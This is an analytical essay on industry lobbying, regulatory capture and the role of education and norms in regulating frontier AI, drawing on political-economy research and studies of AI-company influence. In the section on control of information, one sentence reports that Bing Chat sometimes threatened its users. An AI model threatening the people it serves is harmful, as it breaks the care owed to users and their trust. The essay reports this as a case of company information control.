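# Industry lobbying, education and social norms in the regulation of frontier AI

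## What are the two claims, and what would count as success?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, analyse documents and carry out parts of scientific research. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the money and computing power to build them. *A shrinking path to safety*, from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, notes that the British government used the term for systems still to come when it announced the first global AI Safety Summit in 2023. Several governments have since written rules for the companies that build frontier models, and the companies have lobbied over them. Some observers conclude that this lobbying makes regulation futile. Others answer that regulation can work, but only if education and social norms develop alongside it.

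### Rules on development and rules on uses

A rule on development binds the company that builds a model, regardless of how anyone later uses it. In the mildest version, the company must publish a safety plan, disclose the tests it runs and report serious incidents to the authorities. Stricter versions also require outside testing and audits, and let the government stop a release. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a strict scheme. A qualified third party would test any model above a set threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release. Amodei bases the scheme on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft.

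A rule on uses binds whoever applies the model, such as a hospital or a police force. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard prefers rules of this kind (quoted in Willison 2024). He argued that a model's maker can no more guarantee harmless use than a word processor's maker can, and that holding makers liable would leave only firms that can afford the lawyers. The policy researcher Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), accepted some rules on uses but thought them insufficient. If AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in one day, rules on uses alone would require the police to chase 10,000 cases while the developer had little duty to prevent the next batch.

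Ball adds that a state can keep track of the firms working at the frontier without a huge increase in staff, because there are so few of them. But their small number also helps the firms, because a few large companies can agree on a political position more easily than a hundred medium-sized ones, as the writer Cory Doctorow observed of American telecoms in Pluralistic's *Beyond Revolving Doors and Against Regulatory Nihilism*.

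### Lobbying, capture, norms and education

Lobbying is any attempt by organised interests to influence what lawmakers and officials decide. Campaign spending, which aims to influence who holds office, is separate. Neither is improper in itself. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, notes in *Setting the rules for lobbying* that lobbyists can give decision-makers useful data, but that a few wealthy interests can use the same access to steer policy away from the public interest.

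Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter definition, which the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces. It requires that this happen consistently or repeatedly, "in law or application", and that the industry intend it and bring it about. A weak law that legislators wrote out of their own enthusiasm for AI would therefore not count. Carpenter conceded on ProMarket that the public interest is hard to define, and suggested inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works for an agency that neglects its statute, but much of the argument over frontier AI concerns cases where no statute exists yet, and there the approach does not help.

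A social norm is a shared expectation about behaviour that people uphold through approval and disapproval, without the state. A professional norm is a social norm within an occupation, such as engineers' readiness to report a danger. A written principle becomes a norm only when people lose standing for breaking it. Chesterman (2023) found in *From Ethics to Law* that nearly all AI-ethics documents since 2018 share six themes, including human control and transparency, but that their drafters gave far less thought to putting them into practice. Jack Stilgoe judged in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* (2023) that the ethical principles agreed in 2017 had done little to shape the technology.

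Education includes schooling, professional training and public information. Its aim in this debate is AI literacy, which is the knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly and judge claims and policies about them.

### The claim that lobbying makes regulation futile

Set out as an argument, the first claim has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The companies that build frontier AI have a great deal to lose from rules on development, and a great deal of money and expertise with which to fight them.
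2. Stakes and resources of that size determine policy.
3. Rules on the development of frontier AI will therefore be absent, weak or unenforced.

The step from there to "futile" needs one more assumption, that a weakened rule does no good.

Few people dispute the first premise, but Ball argues that frontier AI also threatens the income of lawyers, schools, hospitals, banks and media companies, which include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. They could lobby an AI regulator too, for instance to require that a licensed professional review AI output, so AI companies would face opponents with their own resources on some questions.

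The argument depends mainly on its second premise. If resources merely influence policy, some rules will get through and the conclusion no longer follows. A Financial Times column, *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* (2026), comes close to the full claim. It argues that companies fight every attempt at regulation, and that although shareholders do not always defeat democracy, "that's the way to bet". The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig made a more careful claim in an interview with John Battelle, *Why Can't We Regulate the Internet Like We Regulate Real Space?* (2024). He said that corporations cannot make the government do whatever they like, but can stop it from doing almost anything. Such a veto bears mainly on whether new rules pass at all. Lessig's evidence is climate change, where forty years of solid data led to an American law that deals with a small part of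 the problem. The example is fair but unusually hard, since limits on carbon affect most of the economy, while rules on frontier development affect a few firms.

Scholars of capture are less fatalistic. In their volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Moss and Carpenter reported that there is no longer compelling evidence for the older view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators. Carpenter has since called capture "neither inevitable nor a death trap for agencies" in *Challenges in Measuring Regulatory Capture*. People who document the AI industry's influence generally don't give up on regulation either. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) map that influence so others can contest it. In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) want governments to confront business interests instead of accommodating them.

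People also use the word "capture" with different assumptions about what the companies want. The economist George Stigler, whom *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". On this view, the industry wants regulation, typically to keep competitors out. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that frontier rules would concentrate power in the established companies, and the R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies the theory to AI safety proposals. So one theory of capture predicts rules that suit the incumbents, while the futility claim predicts hardly any effective rules. A firm that dislikes a bill can exploit this confusion by warning of capture, which a post on the forum LessWrong calls *reverse regulatory capture*.

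Some pessimists do not blame lobbying. Martin Wolf, in a Financial Times column that The Irish Times ran as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), urged governments to try to regulate AI but expected them to fail, mainly because companies are racing one another and the United States is racing China. If he is right, a ban on lobbying would change little. Others think the subject is too difficult for politicians. Jang replies in *We can't regulate AI* that Congress did not need to understand steam engines in 1887 to require reasonable railroad fares.

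### The claim that regulation needs education and norms

The counter-claim has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that education and norms make a good rule more likely to pass, survive and be obeyed. The stronger form is that regulation fails without them. A single rule that worked without a change in education or norms would disprove the stronger form but not the weaker one.

Lessig also could not name any when asked for one new regulation that would deal with AI, and said that democracy itself would have to work differently. He proposes citizens' assemblies, in which a random, representative sample of people receives information that both sides accept as fair, debates the matter face to face, and reaches a decision. On this view, an informed public is close to a precondition for regulation. The Financial Times columnist implies the same condition and despairs of meeting it: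 "we don't know enough even to push for regulating AI". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei is unsure whether social and political systems are ready for the power that AI will bring. The blog Tax Research UK took Amodei to mean that institutions, norms and ethics are all lagging behind.

Advocates of the weaker form make more modest arguments. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study based on 17 expert interviews, recommends more technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding, transparency rules and procedural safeguards. Amodei's policy essay cites public worry about AI as one reason policymakers have become unusually open to action. Political scientists call this kind of public attention salience, and people can pay attention to an issue without being well informed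 about it.

"Education" can mean teaching three different groups. One is the public, which needs to know enough to demand a rule and to notice when lawmakers gut it. Even an informed public may lose. When the US Federal Communications Commission moved in 2017 to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, 1.6 million people wrote in to defend it, by Doctorow's account, and the agency repealed it anyway. Doctorow blames the size of the telecoms companies and the weakness of the agency, and his remedy is to shrink the companies.

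Officials need a different kind of knowledge. Ball points out that regulators in technical fields find it hard not to defer to the firms they oversee, because the firms know more. Training and hiring could narrow that gap without any change in public opinion, although the Edinburgh Futures Institute doubts that technical expertise alone would lead to safety. Engineers, the remaining group, already understand the systems, so their influence depends on whether they feel bound to speak up and whether anyone acts when they do. Lessig, who represented Frances Haugen after she leaked internal documents from Facebook, says the company's engineers repeatedly recommended safety measures and people higher up vetoed them. The engineers already had a professional norm of speaking up, and Lessig concluded that only government could supply the missing pressure.

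### Four tests of success

A rule can succeed or fail at four points: whether a legislature or agency adopts it, whether the final text keeps the provisions that bind companies, whether officials enforce it, and whether it reduces the harm it was meant to address.

A hypothetical state bill requires an outside audit before any company releases a frontier model, with a fine of $50 million for skipping it. The bill passes with both intact. The legislature then gives the responsible office two lawyers, no engineers and no budget for experts. A company releases its model three weeks before the auditor has finished, the office fails to notice, and the company pays no fine. This law passes the first two tests and fails the third. It might still do some good on the fourth, if other companies take the audits seriously out of caution or concern for their reputation. A law can also be enforced perfectly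 and add little safety. Amodei warns that under a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that matter very little could take up 95% of the effort a company spends on compliance.

The empty office also does not prove that lobbyists were at work. Ball describes a real agency in a similar position, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had bipartisan support, but Congress has left the bureau short of money and dependent on outdated computer systems. Ball treats this as a general weakness in how politicians fund administration.

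Timing also matters to the first test, because a rule that arrives twenty years late passes it only in a formal sense. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "deny and delay" playbook that industries have used to put off rules until long after the public needed them. Delay helps companies partly because of a problem that David Collingridge identified in 1980 and that Chesterman applies to AI. Early on, regulators know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and by the time they know enough, control has become slow and expensive.

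People who say that "regulation failed" seldom say what standard they are using. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the columnist Gerald O'Driscoll wrote in the Wall Street Journal that regulation had obviously failed. In the passage, which Carpenter and Moss quote, he accused the responsible agency of acting as a rubber stamp for the oil company BP. His complaint was about enforcement, but "regulation failed" could have meant any of four things, each of which calls for a different remedy.

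| Test | What "regulation failed" means | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | No rule covered the danger | A new law |
| Binding provisions | A rule existed, but without the parts that would have constrained anyone | Amendments |
| Enforcement | The rule was adequate and officials did not apply it | Staff, money and independence for the agency |
| Reduced harm | Officials applied the rule and the harm came anyway | A differently designed rule |

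The futility claim is hard to test because its conclusion covers the first three rows at once. A sceptic can dismiss a new law as weak or, if it is strong, say that nobody will enforce it. The claim can be refuted only if the sceptic names the test in advance. Advocates of education also need to name theirs, since a campaign that gets a bill through a legislature may do nothing for the office with two lawyers.

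## How does lobbying weaken regulation, and when does it fail?

The futility claim depends on the premise that an industry's stakes and resources determine policy. Economists and political scientists have studied that idea since the 1960s. Their theories give good reasons to expect industries to win, but the evidence only partly supports those theories.

### Why five firms can out-organise 300 million people

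Mancur Olson, an American economist, argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. When a group wins a political fight, even members who contributed nothing benefit, so each member is tempted to leave the work to the others, which economists call free riding. The temptation is weaker in a small group, because one member's share of the benefit may exceed the cost of the whole campaign, and the others notice if someone fails to pay. In a group of millions, no single contribution makes a visible difference. Olson thought that large groups overcome this mainly by forcing people to join, as some unions could, or by giving members something that outsiders don't get, such as cheap insurance.

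Suppose a rule would cost five firms $100 million each and give 300 million people $5 each. The public would gain $1.5 billion and the firms would lose $500 million, leaving the country $1 billion better off. Now suppose a $10 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That cut is worth $20 million to each firm, so any one of them would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. If the firms split the bill, each pays $2 million.

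An equally effective campaign for the rule would be worth $1 to each citizen, or $300 million in total, and would cost about three cents per citizen. But a citizen who gives $1 pays for only one ten-millionth of the campaign, so her dollar raises her expected benefit by a ten-millionth of a dollar, while a dollar from one of the firms earns that firm $2. She has little reason even to read about the rule. If her time is worth $20 an hour, fifteen minutes of reading takes $5 worth of it, which is as much as the rule would give her.

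Free public information would save her the fifteen minutes, but it would not give her a selfish reason to donate. People do donate to causes that barely benefit them, out of conviction or because their friends expect it, and Olson's theory has trouble explaining these donations. The firms' advantage also shrinks if someone on the other side has a large stake. An insurer that stood to gain $100 million from the rule would have as much reason to lobby as any of the five firms.

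### What industries get from politicians

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as something that politicians supply to industries in exchange for votes and resources. According to ProMarket (2021), he adopted Olson's conclusion that compact groups of producers are better at collective action than consumers. An industry can ask for cash, limits on new competitors, restrictions on rival products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler expected it to avoid cash as a rule, because new firms would enter the industry to claim a share. American oil refiners had import quotas instead, which by his figures cost consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He thought voters would have rejected the quotas in a direct and informed vote. But voters rarely vote on single issues, and few would find it worthwhile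 to learn what the quotas cost.

Stigler also described the limits of this power. In the early 1930s, railroads wanted low weight limits on trucks, which were taking their freight. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. But across the country, states with more trucks on farms set looser limits, because farmers were powerful too. Occupations that wanted licensing, which keeps out competitors, also faced opposition from other groups. States with many livestock began licensing veterinarians later, apparently because livestock farmers were a well-defined group of customers with a reason to object. Stigler wrote that organised opponents can "weaken, delay, or prevent" such a law.

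Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, built these limits into a more general model in 1976. In the model, a politician seeks as much total support as possible from producers and consumers. Each further favour to the industry wins less additional support and loses more consumer votes, so the politician stops before the industry has everything it wants. Peltzman later pointed out that a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples: established drug companies can afford required safety trials far more easily than small innovators, and many smaller banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010.

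Later scholars admire Stigler's article but generally don't accept its boldest claim, that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. In ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), the editors reject the inference that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

### When the public gets its way

The political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), based on whether a policy's costs and its benefits each fall on a few people or on many.

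| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public against an organised industry, as with pollution controls |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics: an industry gets a favour that few people notice, such as an import quota | Majoritarian politics: neither side has a special reason to organise, as with old-age pensions |

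Stigler's oil quotas are client politics. A safety rule on frontier AI development is closer to entrepreneurial politics, since a few companies pay for it and the benefits are spread across the public. Olson's logic suggests that rules of this kind should almost never pass, yet Congress passed many in the 1960s and 1970s. Wilson credited policy entrepreneurs, the activists, senators or journalists who speak for the unorganised public and often use a scandal or a disaster to win its attention. But that attention fades, and a few years later the officials who apply the law may hear mainly from the firms it binds.

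Pepper Culpepper, also a political scientist, centred his theory on public attention in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He compared the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can eliminate thousands of jobs, but voters seldom follow the rules that govern them. Politicians therefore gained little by mastering the subject and deferred to managers, who knew it well. Much of the decision-making also took place in informal committees where managers had strong influence. Culpepper thought this expertise and deference gave managers more power than campaign donations did. When the public pays more attention, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and the managers' expertise counts for less.

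### What happened on 98 issues in Washington

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues tested whether the richer side wins. To avoid studying only famous cases, they sampled active lobbying organisations and asked a lobbyist from each to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for clinical social workers. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, identified 214 competing sides, and followed each issue for about four years.

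Business was much richer than citizens' groups, as Olson would have predicted. Corporations and trade associations each reported spending an average of about $1 million on lobbying, and citizens' groups less than a fifth of that. Yet a group's resources were only very weakly correlated with whether it got what it wanted. None of the correlations reached 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

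One reason is that wealthy interests often faced other wealthy interests. Oil refiners, for example, were isolated when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to cut the sulfur in gasoline. Environmentalists and car makers both supported the cut, and the science was strong. The rule went through, and nobody made a serious legislative effort to repeal it. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources, and on those money did seem to matter. Defenders of existing policy kept it in six of the seven cases where they were much richer, and policy changed in five of the twelve cases where the challengers were much richer.

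The other reason is inertia. Policy stayed the same on nearly 70% of the issues for two years and on about 60% for four. After controlling for other factors, Baumgartner and colleagues found that moving a side defending existing policy from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised its predicted chance of success over two years from 76% to 94%. The same move raised a challenger's chance from 17% to 32%. After four years the effect was weaker for defenders and no longer detectable for challengers, so money seems to have helped more in delaying decisions than in settling them. The White House's position had a larger effect than resources. Defenders had an 88% chance of keeping existing policy for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was.

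Inertia helps AI companies until a legislature passes a rule, because they only have to prevent one. After that, inertia hinders them, because they have to get the existing rule changed.

The study found that policy was hardly more likely to change on issues that attracted more attention. This doesn't necessarily contradict Culpepper, because he was explaining who wins, and the public can win on a prominent issue by keeping a policy it already prefers. The sample also contained very few issues of the highest salience.

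A more serious limitation is that the study begins with existing policy, which may already reflect decades of lobbying. For example, an industry that won a tax break in 1960 only has to block changes to keep it in 2000. Some problems also never become issues. In its review of the book, the Cato Institute notes the finding that money secures a place in Washington policymaking but not victory, and that the concerns of the poor are missing from the congressional agenda.

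### Gilens and Page and their critics

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page came to a more pessimistic conclusion in 2014. They found that the views of middle-income Americans had almost no measurable effect on US policy once they accounted for the views of the affluent and the positions of organised groups. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income and affluent people and the positions of leading interest groups and industries.

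Critics replied that the study included too few conflicts between rich and middle-income Americans to show much about who wins them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) also argued that the original statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and that its method tends to underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens.

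The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that a small elite of lobbying organisations may explain why Gilens and Page found so much influence and Baumgartner so little. This is plausible, but Baumgartner's team had counted how many organisations on *Fortune*'s list of the 25 most powerful lobbies supported each side, and found no relationship between that number and success. On 17 issues, members of the list opposed one another. The choice of issues may explain more of the difference, because pollsters ask about prominent proposals, while Baumgartner's sample included many that the public had never heard of.

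### Why firms lobby even when it rarely changes the outcome

Heavy spending on lobbying is usually worth the money, even though resources predict so little about outcomes. If a rule would cost a firm $500 million, each percentage point the firm adds to the chance of defeating it is worth $5 million in expected value. A $3 million campaign that raises that chance from 60% to 61% therefore brings the firm an average net gain of $2 million.

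The campaign will almost certainly make no difference in any one fight. The firm would spend $300 million over 100 such fights, win 61 instead of 60, and save $500 million. It would still lose 39, and an observer could reasonably describe its lobbying as ineffective. A researcher comparing fights with and without such a campaign would need nearly 40,000 of each to detect the difference reliably. A weak correlation across 98 issues therefore can't rule out effects large enough to make lobbying profitable.

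Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015) found something close to this example in real data. Kang traced 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008, when energy firms and associations spent about $608 million on lobbying. Congress enacted only 45 of the policies. On average, the combined lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points, partly because supporters' and opponents' efforts partly offset each other. A coalition lobbying alone would have needed to spend $3 million or more to change the chance by 1.2 points. But the average policy was worth over $500 million to a coalition, so 1.2 points were worth about $6 million. Kang estimated average returns on lobbying of 137% to 152%.

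Kang estimated these returns with a model that assumes firms lobby rationally. Disclosure reports did not show how much a coalition spent on each policy, so she inferred the amounts by assuming that each coalition spends until another dollar would only just pay for itself. Her figures show how rational lobbying and tiny effects can coexist, but they are not independent proof that firms lobby rationally.

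Lobbying can also have a much larger effect on a few bills than it does on average. In 2009, the House of Representatives passed a climate bill that would have put a price on carbon emissions, but it died in the Senate. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports research on the bill by Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, who found that firms expecting to lose money from it lobbied more effectively than firms expecting to gain. They estimated that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. Frontier AI rules probably resemble that bill more than the typical energy policy in Kang's data, since they are prominent and the companies have a lot to lose.

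### What happens after a law reaches an agency

Legislators usually leave much of the detail of a law to an agency. In the United States, the agency publishes a draft rule, invites written comments from anyone, considers them, and issues a final rule. Few voters follow this process, so Culpepper's theory predicts that business will do well in it.

Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from business influenced the content of final rules, and business had more influence where it submitted a larger share of the comments. Lobbyists get another chance when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews a rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 of these reviews and found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied. They found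 no such effect when only public interest groups did.

More recent work suggests that the process serves business less than earlier studies implied. Alexander Love (2026) compared agencies' citations of comments with changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to the summary of his results in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026), about two-thirds of the citations came with no change to that text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials answer companies' lawyers at length to build a record that will stand up in court. Counting citations alone would therefore overstate companies' influence.

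Many of the changes agencies make in response to comments are minor. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests for substantive changes succeeded much less often.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, examined individual obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions threshold, in 36 EPA rulemakings with about 70,000 comments. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. But when they compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was too uncertain to count as evidence that comments had caused the revisions. Most revisions concerned obligations that nobody had commented on. Officials may have had second thoughts,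 or someone may have persuaded them in a meeting instead of submitting a comment.

Public pressure can also reach agencies, though mostly indirectly. The *Conclusion* of Devin Judge-Lord's study of pressure campaigns reports that large campaigns tend to attract members of Congress, and that coalitions backed by more members are more likely to win.

### Why influence is hard to measure and capture harder to prove

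Firms spend most on lobbying when a rule threatens them, which is also when their opponents are strongest, so heavy spending often accompanies defeat even if it helped. Lobbying can just as easily look more effective than it was. A legislator from an oil district may vote with oil companies because they employ her constituents, and she might have done so without meeting a lobbyist.

The result also depends on what researchers count as a win. Kang describes a bill on domestic energy production that failed in 2008, although Congress enacted its solar tax credit as part of the bank bailout. A researcher tracking only the bill would have recorded a defeat for the solar industry. Similarly, Leahey argues in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* that researchers studying agencies should track individual obligations rather than whole documents. A rule can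 be counted as a success even if it has lost its most important clause.

Proposals that nobody makes are even harder to study. Kang acknowledges that lobbyists may shape which policies Congress discusses, and that their mere presence in Washington may deter some proposals. If a senator expects a fight she can't win and drops an audit requirement from a bill before introducing it, no vote or comment will show it.

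Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard of proof for capture. Their definition requires intent and action by the industry, so a researcher needs evidence of both. The researcher must also state and defend a view of what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it. Tran and colleagues note that Carpenter does not accept a match between a rule and one group's preferences as sufficient proof of capture.

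Suppose a state legislature removes an outside-audit requirement from a frontier AI bill after AI companies oppose it. The companies got the text they wanted, but their lobbying may not have been the reason. The state's budget office may have objected to the cost, universities may have feared that the requirement would cover their own models, or legislators may have learned that there were too few qualified auditors. The evidence of capture would be much stronger if the sponsor's emails showed that she considered the audits necessary and affordable, and gave them up only after the companies threatened to fund a challenger. If no such evidence were required, people could call any rule captured, even a sensible one, because a company happened to like it. But requiring it means that some real capture will go unproven, because the evidence often consists of private conversations.

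### Which premise survives

The research supports the first premise of the futility claim, that AI companies have enough at stake and the resources to fight rules on development, and it explains why their small number makes this easier. It does not support the second premise, that such stakes and resources determine policy. They improve an industry's chances, most of all when the industry is trying to prevent a new rule, when no other wealthy interest opposes it, and when the public isn't paying attention. Rich industries still lose when those conditions don't hold, and a hostile president can matter more than their money.

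The evidence against the futility claim has gaps. Nearly all of it comes from American federal politics, and it mostly concerns whether the government adopted a policy and what the text contained. Little of it covers enforcement, where an industry might recover what it lost in the legislature.

A weakened rule can still do some good, contrary to the claim's remaining assumption. Carpenter and Moss distinguish between strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, and weak capture, where industry has reduced the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off with it. For example, a company might get an audit requirement removed but still have to report serious incidents. Whether that duty is worth having depends on what officials do with the reports.

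## How do AI companies influence policy, and what limits that influence?

There is less research on AI companies' influence than on lobbying in general, and it is newer. Most of it describes what the companies do without measuring how often they succeed.

An early study, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024. Kevin Wei and colleagues spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of them worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed each expert a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Six ways each came up in at least seven interviews.

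### Six channels of influence

Agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews, means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. For example, companies have urged lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes IBM's chief privacy officer recommending this to the Senate as "precision regulation". A senator who accepts that framing may spend months on hiring software and medical devices without considering a rule on development. Companies can also set the agenda by acting first. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, and some experts worried that such policies would become the template for law. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful, since self-regulation can be useful.

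Direct advocacy, which includes private meetings, dinners and briefings, came up in thirteen interviews. One expert said that elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Companies also recruit people who know lawmakers. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. The hire may have helped, but Microsoft was also one of the biggest companies in AI and might have got both seats anyway.

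Research funding came up in ten interviews. Universities rarely have enough computing power to study large models, so many academics depend on companies for it. A company can also gain influence without changing anyone's mind, by finding academics who already agree with it and paying for their professorships or their time off teaching. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". These researchers can publish more and win promotion, so their views gain prominence even if they are all honest.

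*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, describes a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence of risk before committing to major rules. Five of the researchers had undisclosed ties to companies that such rules might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues don't show that these ties changed the argument, and the article also called for incident reporting and a registry. But a policymaker advised to wait for more evidence would want to know which advisers might profit from the delay.

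Control of information came up in nine interviews. Companies have this control because they know far more about their systems than anyone else and decide what to release. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers and regulators could not learn from it.

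Companies can also publish selectively, or judge good and bad news by different standards. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found an example in research on Facebook, which Meta owns. An internal study of the platform's benefits for well-being accepted results that had up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there was no real effect. Joint studies with outside academics on the 2020 US election used a much stricter method. In one of them, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. A difference that large had a 1.5% probability of arising by chance, but it no longer counted as significant after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. The correction is good practice, because a researcher who tests many outcomes will find some false effects, but the study of benefits was held to a looser standard.

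Seven interviews covered status, meaning the prestige of people who build AI. One expert said executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside critics as old and out of date, and claim that only "builders" understand the technology well enough to know it is safe. Another thought some politicians adopt executives' views because they want to be seen with the executives. The press can reinforce this prestige. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the New York Times's coverage of AI tended to present people from industry as experts and people from civil society as sceptics.

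Companies also influence policy through the media, which came up in seven interviews. In the same analysis, representatives of technology companies supplied 67% of the newspaper's quotes and civil society supplied 6%. This may be partly because journalists were covering the companies' products. Companies also pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets, although two of the experts pointed out that some outlets are strongly hostile to the technology industry.

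### What interviews and news counts cannot show

The interview counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, but they are weak evidence of how much it changed policy. Agenda-setting came up about twice as often as status, but one friendship between a senator and a chief executive could matter more than a dozen policy papers. The experts were also not a random sample, and some came through personal referrals. They had little to say about enforcement, because no government they discussed was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Most did not think the industry had captured US policy, although many worried about its influence.

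Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups, ranging from lobbying and political donations to exaggerating what a technology can do and disregarding existing laws. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, which appeared in 15.

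These numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from a collection they had built, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from periods around three AI summits and the European Union's negotiations over its AI Act. Companies are unlikely to have almost stopped lobbying at those times. Reporters at a summit can quote the speeches but seldom see the private meetings.

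Classifying the articles was also difficult. Two researchers labelled each one independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. The definition is also broad. A company that breaks copyright law counts as using a mechanism of capture, whereas under Carpenter and Moss's definition it would also have to turn the law or its enforcement away from the public interest. The 249 instances are therefore not a count of captured rules, and the study makes no claim about whether the mechanisms changed any regulation.

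### What senators repeated

To look for industry's influence in what lawmakers said, Leach analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Senators and industry witnesses shared the ideas that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies had to stay ahead to protect American values.

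Senators sometimes repeated companies' claims about AI's benefits without the caveats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that his company hoped to help cure cancer but that its current systems could not do so. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also said that a pause in AI development, which some experts had asked for, was not going to happen, so companies had no need to lobby him against one.

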